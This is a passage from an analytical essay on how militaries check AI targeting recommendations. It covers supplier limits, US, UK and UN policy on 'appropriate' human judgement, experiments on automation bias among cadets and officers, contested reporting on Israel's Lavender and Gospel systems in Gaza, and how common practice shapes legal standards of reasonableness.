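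This danger is greatest if courts examine strikes only one by one. If a record of the whole list survives, the duty to verify targets lets courts consider all of it by asking whether the commander could feasibly have checked more of the targets.

### Maps, radar and staff summaries

Commanders have always depended on other people to select the information they see. Cartographers choose what to draw, radar engineers choose which echoes to filter out, and a staff officer may cut a forty-page report to one page. The crew of the Vincennes used large screens that did not show altitude. Klonowska concedes that reasonableness was arguably never the product of one person's mind, and Woodcock found that existing targeting practice produces the same kinds of mistakes she attributes to AI.

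The objection answers the claim that software has corrupted a once-independent judgement, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat a machine-learning model like another map. A staff officer can usually tell a commander why a paragraph is missing, but with many models nobody can give an equivalent explanation. A model may also change between two shifts, whereas a printed map stays the same until someone issues a new edition.

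Scale is a more doubtful difference between human and AI errors. Klonowska told Cakmak that human errors tend to be isolated, while one faulty algorithm can spread mistakes through connected systems. This is true of a tired analyst's errors, but a wrong map can also mislead every unit that uses it. AI can repeat an error much faster, though, and people may question it less because they assume the software is objective.

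### Suppliers and their limits

Suppliers influence what users come to expect by setting the default threshold, designing the screen layout and making claims about accuracy. Klonowska points out that the law of war binds states but does not directly bind companies, though a company's design choices affect whether users can comply with it.

AI companies also limit how customers may use their models. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that these "red lines" set a very low standard. Their essay appeared in August 2026, following a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began that February. They object that companies concentrate on extreme cases, such as weapons that operate without human involvement, while helping to build systems that select and rank targets for people to approve. A soldier who hears that the supplier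 forbids fully autonomous weapons might reasonably conclude that pressing "confirm" is all the supervision expected of them.

Such limits still have some value, since they may rule out the worst uses. But they don't help an analyst decide how long to look at a detection. Klonowska adds that the dispute showed how unclear AI companies had been about how the military would use their systems.

Shoker and Dorsey find a similar gap in testing. The leading companies set most of their own safety standards for large language models, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Companies mostly test models in controlled conditions, which reveals little about how a tired officer would use one while a superior waits for an answer. Shoker and Dorsey want states to test the model together with its data, display, users, chain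 of command and pace of work. Klonowska has a similar view of where reasonable decisions come from.

They give an example of a claim that needs such a test. The Pentagon reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant and a new layer of civilian data for Maven cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent. The figure measures speed and does not show whether the information was as accurate as before.

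Shoker and Dorsey would require states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, and companies to supply the information states need to do so. That seems the right place for the burden of proof, because outsiders can't inspect the software and the people being bombed can't test it. But if engineers update a model every few weeks, proof from January may not hold in March. A contract could require the supplier to report, for each new version, how often detections with a confidence score of 0.9 were correct in conditions like those the force is facing. It could also let the force keep the old version until it has seen that figure.

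## What policy and training tell personnel, and how they rely on AI in tests

The best-known policies on military AI call for armed forces to keep human judgement "appropriate" and to train people properly. They do not specify details such as how long an analyst should look at a detection, which instructors and units have to work out themselves. The policies' main concern is that people will trust machines too much, but experiments with soldiers and cadets only partly support it.

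### Five policies and the word "appropriate"

The oldest of these policies, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care. The directive also calls for training that teaches them what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

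The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's latest revision to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

The directive is about weapons, so it applies only loosely to software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. CSIS points out that treating the kill chain itself (the sequence from detection to strike) as a weapon system would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

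The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is more relevant to an analyst's work because it covers military AI in general. It asks states to train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits, make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, but Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that the Biden administration had started to implement it before leaving office in January 2025. Its standing in Washington since then is unclear.

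International summits on responsible military AI have produced similar language in the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint calls for personnel to be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs, but gives no measure of "adequately". Neither text is binding. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not.

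A UN group of governmental experts has spent several years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 draft, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group's 18 December draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It would not cover decision-support software that waits for a person to confirm each target.

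Delegates were still arguing about the wording in early 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that states agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement. But they did not agree to negotiate a treaty, so the group's wording on automation bias is not binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to US and Russian opposition.

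Britain's JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including decision support. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it still appears to be in force. It makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. It is written mainly for people who buy, build and approve systems, so an analyst would learn more from it about who approved the software than about when to doubt it. Lushenko quotes another phrase from a 2024 ministry document, "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves the same gap as the American wording.

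There is a good reason for the vagueness. In 2018 the United States told the UN group that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. But if one targeting cell checks each nomination for ten minutes and another for thirty seconds, both can report that they exercised appropriate judgement, and none of the five policies would clearly contradict either.

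### From principle to procedure

The AutoPractices project has tried to turn such principles into working habits. Ingvild Bode leads it at the University of Southern Denmark, and its team includes a researcher from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The project used a survey, interviews and two workshops to gather suggestions from 47 people, including lawyers, current and former soldiers, engineers and campaigners. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sorts the suggestions into eight themes and arranges them by stage of a system's life, from before development to retirement.

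Some of the suggestions concern what an analyst sees. The interface should show which tasks belong to the software and which to the person, and make clear when the system isn't working as planned. Users should keep reporting problems to developers after the system is in service. Forces should write limits on the software's role into targeting doctrine and rules of engagement, and avoid reducing the person's part to a veto or a nominal approval, which is roughly what Bode found in air defence.

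The project also specifies that people must understand the system well enough to foresee its effects, have time to deliberate and decide, and be able to act in a way that changes how the system is used. These requirements are more useful than "appropriate" because it is clear when a unit fails to meet them. For example, an analyst who gets five seconds per target has no time to deliberate, however well trained.

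One contributor's suggestion to "trust but verify" is less helpful. Nadibaidze explains it as having sufficient confidence in the system while people remain the final arbiters, but an analyst would still need to know how much confidence is sufficient and what counts as verifying. The suggestions are selected experts' opinions about what forces should do, so they aren't evidence of what units do. The team planned to follow them with a practical toolkit in December 2025.

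People closer to the work have to fill in the details. Suppose a doctrine writer interprets "appropriate judgement" to mean that nobody may confirm a building from a single source. An instructor then teaches that the second source should be less than a day old, and a supervisor adds that analysts must call a colleague over if there is a school nearby. These rules are all compatible with the directive, but so is a neighbouring cell's practice of accepting week-old images and never calling anyone over.

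General education about AI does not settle such details either. The US Military Academy at West Point teaches all its cadets core skills in working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Such teaching might still help future officers judge better when to accept a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues tested whether cadets do this better than civilians of the same age.

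### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Their experiment repeats one that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, so the sample contained few experts.

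Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most trials an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It varied all of this at random, along with whether the advice was right.

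Of the 529 West Point cadets invited through a compulsory course, 236 took the test in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the five easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
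| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the table understate how often people followed AI advice when it was wrong. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about the number expected if they count all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. In that model, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following the wrong advice, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still did much better, but following one wrong recommendation in twelve is a lot if each recommendation is a proposed target.

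Kahn and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that cadets reject good advice about as often as civilians do. They count the 229 and 718 trials in the table's last row as algorithm aversion. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' trials, the cadets failed to switch in almost nine out of ten of those. Many must already have had the right answer, so the AI agreed with them. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. If they did as well in the test, the AI agreed with them in roughly 200 of the 229 trials, and they kept a wrong answer against good advice in only about 30. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

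The cadets' skill also complicates the comparison with civilians. The public got 52 percent of the practice pictures right, about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so it seems harsh to call that a bias. In the model, however, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for those scores. The cadets may also have had more chances to be misled, since wrong advice can mislead only a person who started with the right answer.

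Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They were keener on its benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Yet in the model, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors either. The difference might come from military training in general, from the kind of student West Point admits, or from the cadets taking a test about aircraft more seriously than people answering an online survey.

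The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent), with roughly a thousand trials of each kind. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike. The absolute rates are uncertain because the paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5 percent in one place and 14 percent in another, but the public switched far more often by either count.

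Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the "extensively tested" adviser had been more accurate, but it was no more likely to be right, because they assigned the descriptions and the right answers separately and at random. Relying more on a system described as well tested is sensible when the description is honest, and officers usually have little else to judge it by. But the result also suggests that a supplier could increase officers' reliance on a system by overstating its testing.

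Several other limits make it hard to apply the findings to a targeting cell. Cadets are students, and years of service could make them more or less careful. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and a similar group in 2025 might have trusted AI more or less. No lives depended on the participants' answers. The test also could not measure failures to act, because participants who had an adviser always received advice.

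### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In a larger and more realistic study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

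Giving participants more detailed information made them more willing to act on the machine's recommendations, which removed the difference between the machine and the human. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, describes this as reducing aversion and encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. It may have done both, but greater willingness to act on the recommendations is an improvement only if they are sound. To test whether the extra detail improved participants' judgment, researchers would need to mix sound recommendations with faulty ones and see whether it helped people tell them apart.

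The finding of no automation bias is also limited, because the experiment compared trust in a machine with trust in a human officer. People who trusted both too much would show no bias towards the machine. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits. It is still good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to software just because it is software, which Shereshevsky thinks legal scholars have repeated until it sounds like established fact.

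Users may also ignore a system. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes experiments that put participants in realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded what they did. The researchers found that people do not necessarily consider the system's data. An officer who ignores the system's advice avoids over-relying on it but also misses any warning it gives.

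Automation bias is still a real concern, since the public in the West Point comparison followed wrong advice fairly often and even the cadets sometimes did. But the training that the Political Declaration recommends and the UN group's sentence are both aimed at over-reliance. If the Israeli results hold elsewhere, a course that only warned against trusting machines too much would make some officers who already tend to distrust them even more distrustful.

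### What makes senior officers trust AI

Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, studied officers much further into their careers than the cadets. In October 2023, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read a scenario in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The survey described the technology by nine attributes, including its precision, its autonomy, its purpose, who regulates it and how many civilians die. Each officer rated nine descriptions from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Because the survey combined the attributes at random, he could estimate how much each one changed the rating by itself.

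Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most. Trust was 0.31 points lower for a technology with the highest death toll than for one that killed at most two civilians. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 points over moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a design that kept some human control. Officers also trusted the technology somewhat less when people operated it entirely by hand, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. They trusted it more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. Whether it was on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did learning which other countries had it.

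International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and average trust under US regulation was almost as high. One officer said international oversight was important for compliance with international law. These officers may be more comfortable with outside rules than their government, which helped block a treaty mandate in Geneva three years later. But the survey presented international regulation in a single reassuring line, and officers might like a real treaty less once it restricted something they wanted to do.

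Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, and argues that they probably apply at lower levels too. The scenario itself described a technology used in the field and its results. It also gave officers the number of civilians who would die, which an analyst looking at a yellow box can't know in advance. The officers' ratings may therefore reflect approval of an outcome more than willingness to rely on an uncertain output.

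The officers' comments are more relevant to the analyst's problem. One wanted accuracy above 95 percent from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", while accepting that AI would be a big part of the future. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concludes that service members generally question the merits of teaming with machines in such a war. But people who express wariness in a questionnaire may still fail to check an AI system's output carefully at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

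### Individuals and shared expectations

All these experiments measure how individuals respond. Hart's test for a norm also requires that colleagues criticise those who depart from it. In the West Point test, nobody complained when a cadet answered slowly, and no supervisor asked why a cadet had overridden the AI. The cadets' low error rate could come from a shared standard of care, or from 236 people being careful for separate reasons.

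Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks and suggests that senior officers have absorbed a strong professional culture. A shared norm would produce similar answers, but so could similar careers and selection by the same institution, even among officers who had never discussed AI with each other. Lushenko also cites research in which people came to trust AI by watching how others used it, and notes that leaders shape such behaviour through formal and informal norms. An experiment on people working alone cannot measure either influence.

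Kahn and colleagues also point out that analysts who trust a system more than its accuracy warrants need not be biased, because they may be following their unit's standing procedures. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could, for example, give several teams the same software, tell half of them that the previous shift had confirmed a hundred targets an hour, and count how often each team's members opened a second source.

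Researchers also have established ways to measure what people think others expect. In a method that the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013, researchers describe an action and pay participants for correctly guessing how appropriate most other participants will judge it. An armed force could show its analysts a recording of someone confirming a target after five seconds and ask them to guess how their colleagues would judge it. If analysts in one cell agreed that five seconds was fine and those in another agreed that it was negligent, that would be much better evidence of two local norms than any average error rate.

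The analysts' answers might differ considerably from their private views. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve the use of AI they do not trust. They may be following orders, or they may assume that their colleagues trust it. Every analyst in a cell could doubt that thirty seconds is enough to confirm a target and still take only thirty seconds, because each believes that the others consider it enough.

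## Gaza: how much checking was expected in wartime use

Experiments show how individual officers respond to a machine's advice. The Israeli campaign in Gaza is the best-documented case of a whole force deciding during a war how much checking such advice needed. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they say.

The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026).

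Three Israeli systems are at issue. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. Lavender similarly suggests people, though the Israeli military describes it differently. Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a list and alerts a targeting officer when one enters his family's home.

### What the officers described

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

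In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. That meant tens of thousands of men, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior ones. Lavender, which was trained on the characteristics of known militants, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

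For about two weeks, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 percent correct. On that basis, the officers said, the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists. Nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind a name or ask why the system had chosen it. For junior suspects, the one remaining check was that the target was a man, because the military wing has no women, and listening to a voice was enough to confirm this.

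The army kept slower checks for senior militant commanders. One officer defended this by saying that a junior militant was not worth the time. As a result, officers checked least where Israeli intelligence had known least to begin with.

### Where the figures come from

The 90 percent figure at least measures the right thing, the share of the system's selections that were correct. But the people who graded the sample worked for the intelligence service that supplied the data, and no outsider has seen their results.

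It is also unclear what the graders counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of a person's "affiliation with Hamas", while a senior officer he calls B. took the result to mean that 10 percent were not in the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a policeman could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the graders counted such policemen as correct, more than 10 percent of the people on the list were not lawful targets.

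Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 people marked. B. called it a peak and said the number changed constantly with the threshold for counting someone as an operative. He said officers attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. At times a broader definition of an operative included police and civil defence workers. Later writers sometimes omit that the figure was described as a peak. A Lieber Institute article on facial recognition in Gaza states that Lavender generated "at least" 37,000 recommendations, where Abraham wrote "as many as".

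The twenty-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He said he did dozens of these reviews a day. Sixty would have taken twenty minutes, so he could have spent longer on each unless other duties filled his shift. The required check was so small that he needed only twenty seconds.

### The sample-check arithmetic

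If Lavender marked 37,000 people, one in ten of them by mistake, it wrongly marked about 3,700. This assumes the error rate in the sample held for the whole list.

Chance alone makes the figure uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, a 90 percent result would be compatible with a true error rate of roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Changes to the threshold could matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list held 20,000 names when the army took its sample, and that officers later lowered the threshold until it held 37,000. If three in ten of the added names were wrong, the list would contain 2,000 errors from the first group and 5,100 from the second. The total of 7,100 is almost twice the usual estimate. Abraham's sources do not mention a second sample.

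The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent. This may be consistent with the earlier figure. If 80 percent was the lowest acceptable score and the scores were calibrated, the average for everyone above it would be higher, and could well be 90 percent.

The figure of 3,700 also counts people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the air force attacked. But it probably leaves out many mistakes about location. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking a sample only for whether the named men belonged to Hamas would have missed these errors.

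The figure also excludes civilians who died beside a correctly identified man. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. remembered the limit starting at 15, dropping to five after a week and then rising again. Under limits like these, most civilian deaths could come from strikes on people Lavender had correctly identified.

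### What the Israeli military says it requires

The military immediately denied most of this. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

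*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (the Israel Defense Forces) published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, gives a fuller account. Under the process it describes, a trained analyst must identify the target. If Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must examine the sources behind the suggestion and decide independently whether it is valid. If a person's name appears in Lavender, that is not enough by itself to treat them as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding.

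An operational commander decides whether to strike, considering legal, humanitarian and operational factors. For each strike, staff must take feasible precautions and estimate the military advantage and the harm to civilians. The IDF says its procedures do not allow strikes by category without these individual assessments.

The IDF adds that the tools can't be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". Under that rule, even a sample showing 99 percent accuracy could not have replaced the check on each person.

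The IDF's account describes rules but includes no figures on how often staff followed them. The IDF does not say when each rule took effect, so it is unclear whether the same text applied in October 2023. It also does not mention Where's Daddy?, the sample or the length of a review.

The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Abraham does not quote him naming Lavender.

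### From two human sources to one

Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024) supports parts of both accounts. The Washington Post investigation, published that December, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people.

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Two people told the Post that staff had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut the requirement to one when the war began. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

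The Post also heard of much weaker checks. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

Commanders may not have known which of these checks a target had gone through. An analyst could click through to the information that led to a prediction, but the daily reports for senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. A commander who wanted more checking of machine-derived targets would have had trouble identifying them.

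Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote to their West Point study that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite only the Post's article. Its range of three minutes to five hours counts against treating twenty seconds as typical, but the article also includes checks of only the target's sex, which could take seconds, and cases with no corroboration. B. also never said he had only twenty seconds.

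The second half of their view fits Abraham's reporting better than they suggest. A command that approves a list because 90 percent of a sample was correct has accepted a confidence level. Kahn and colleagues equate such levels with Israel's rules of engagement, but rules of engagement can allow an attack on any Hamas fighter without specifying how sure an officer must be that a man is one.

The Post's staffing figure allows a rough estimate of how much time longer checks would have taken. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had a combined 2,400 hours a day. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a little over two and a half days. Spending five hours on each would have taken eleven weeks. The real times would have been longer because the staff also had to vet Gospel's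 suggestions, and the army could argue that delay gave fighters time to disperse. Even so, a ten-minute check on every name looks practicable over a campaign of months, provided the analysts had a source that could reveal a mistake.

### Agreement, dispute and missing records

| | Abraham | The Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score | Cross-referenced intelligence on operatives |
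| Check on a junior suspect | Sex only, after about two weeks | One human-derived source; at times sex only, or nothing | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |
| Time for each review | About 20 seconds, from one officer | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
| Limit on civilian deaths | Fixed at up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant | About 15, citing the group Breaking the Silence | A separate assessment for each strike |

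All three accept that Israeli analysts used Gospel and Lavender and that people formally approved the strikes. The IDF and the officers who criticize it also agree that any member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. They disagree about whether Lavender predicts membership, whether analysts really examined each name, and whether commanders weighed each strike separately.

The public does not know what threshold applied on any given day, how many names analysts rejected, how long an average review took, or how many people on the list the air force attacked. The IDF presumably has records of some of this.

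Later work has added witnesses and analysis but not those records. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates the law of war.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. It includes testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Its makers call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional (Abraham and Szor, *'NAZA'*, 2026). Abraham also wrote the 2024 report, so the film does not independently confirm it.

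The IDF rejected the film's claim that it had approved a strike expected to risk 500 civilian deaths. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports the IDF's reply that there is no evidence for the claim and that nobody can independently verify the interviewee's service and role. That objection is reasonable against any single witness but weaker against the reports of male-only checks. Both Abraham and the Post heard those reports from people who had worked with the systems or knew them well, though some of the same people may have spoken to both.

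### Who set the expectation

If the IDF's account is complete, a written procedure set the expected level of checking, and an analyst who spent twenty seconds on a name violated that procedure, as did the intelligence officer who approved the result. But B. described doing this dozens of times a day, and the IDF would still have to explain why no supervisor stopped the practice.

In Abraham's account, the command set the expectation by approving the lists and fixing the number of civilians who could die. This differs from the drift Snook described in Iraq, where local practice moved away from the rules without anyone ordering it. B. also described a more gradual change, in which staff at first checked that the machine wasn't confused and "at some point" relied on it. Both accounts may be true, since the sample may have given official approval to confidence that had already grown through use.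 The Post's sources hold both the army and some units responsible, because the army halved the required evidence and those units then dropped the rest.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. He is right that people decided how much checking was enough, but Lavender's developers also affected what had to be checked. A source who worked with them said they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, which made the system more likely to mark civilians.

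Pressure to produce targets came from the top. Ben Daniel relays the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets." B. said that people further down "really shouted at us" to produce more.

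By Hart's test, this kind of shouting is evidence of a norm about output. Nobody in these accounts describes a reprimand for checking too little. One officer told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". The decision made sense to him then and seemed serious only later.

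## How informal expectations and legal standards change each other

Suppose intelligence units in several armies came to spend about twenty seconds checking each of a machine's suggestions, as B. says he did. If one of their strikes reached a court, the defence could call officers from other units to testify that twenty seconds was normal. Their testimony could affect what judges expect of a competent officer and which checks they consider feasible, though it would not change the text of any treaty. If the habit spread far enough, it might also affect how states interpret the rules. Legal standards also shape informal expectations, because lawyers and commanders turn legal duties into daily routines.

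### What other officers do

The reasonable commander is imaginary, so to decide what this person would have done, judges can look at what real commanders do, using manuals, training courses and the testimony of experienced officers. If nearly every competent unit opens a second image before confirming a target, a unit that doesn't would need to explain why.

It is less clear how much weight to give common conduct relative to ideas of what people ought to do. In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues studied how people combine the two. They surveyed 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States about 33 quantities, most of them from everyday life. They randomly assigned each person to estimate the average amount, the ideal amount or the legally reasonable amount. Because each person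 gave only one kind of estimate, nobody could choose a reasonable amount halfway between their own average and ideal estimates.

| Question and country | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial, Germany | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters, Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| Loud events a year at a field near homes, Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
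| Servings of vegetables a month, Italy | 26 | 30 | 60 |

These median answers are typical. In nine of the ten countries, the reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85 percent of the questions. A small group of Polish legal experts showed the same pattern. Excluding ties, the share was still above half everywhere except Lithuania, where it was just under half. India was the exception, at 30 percent, about what chance would produce. The Indian answers were also odd in other ways. For example, the median "ideal" share of pupils who are bullied was higher than the average share, so some participants may have misunderstood the task.

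People's idea of what is reasonable therefore seems to mix what is common with what is good. If poor checking became common, it would probably start to look more reasonable, though less so than if people judged by the average alone. For example, if people think an ideal check takes twenty minutes and an average one takes ten, they would probably call something in between reasonable. If the average fell to thirty seconds, the time they consider reasonable could fall a long way.

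The survey does not show how far it would fall, and the answers varied widely. On the wait for a trial, the German answer was almost nine-tenths of the way from the average to the ideal, while the Italian answer on vegetables was only about an eighth of the way. The survey also did not test whether changing what is common changes people's judgements, but an earlier American experiment by Christopher Jaeger, which Tobia and colleagues describe, did. Jaeger gave 99 people accounts of accidents and told them that either 10 or 90 percent of others in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution. The percentage affected whether participants found the defendant negligent, but whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. The instructions may have encouraged participants to rely on what was common, since they defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care".

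None of these people judged an attack, and officers or war-crimes judges might reason differently. The ideal can also change. If instructors teach that a thirty-second check is good practice, new analysts may never learn the higher standard that would otherwise have kept their idea of a reasonable check from falling so far.

### When a whole profession is careless

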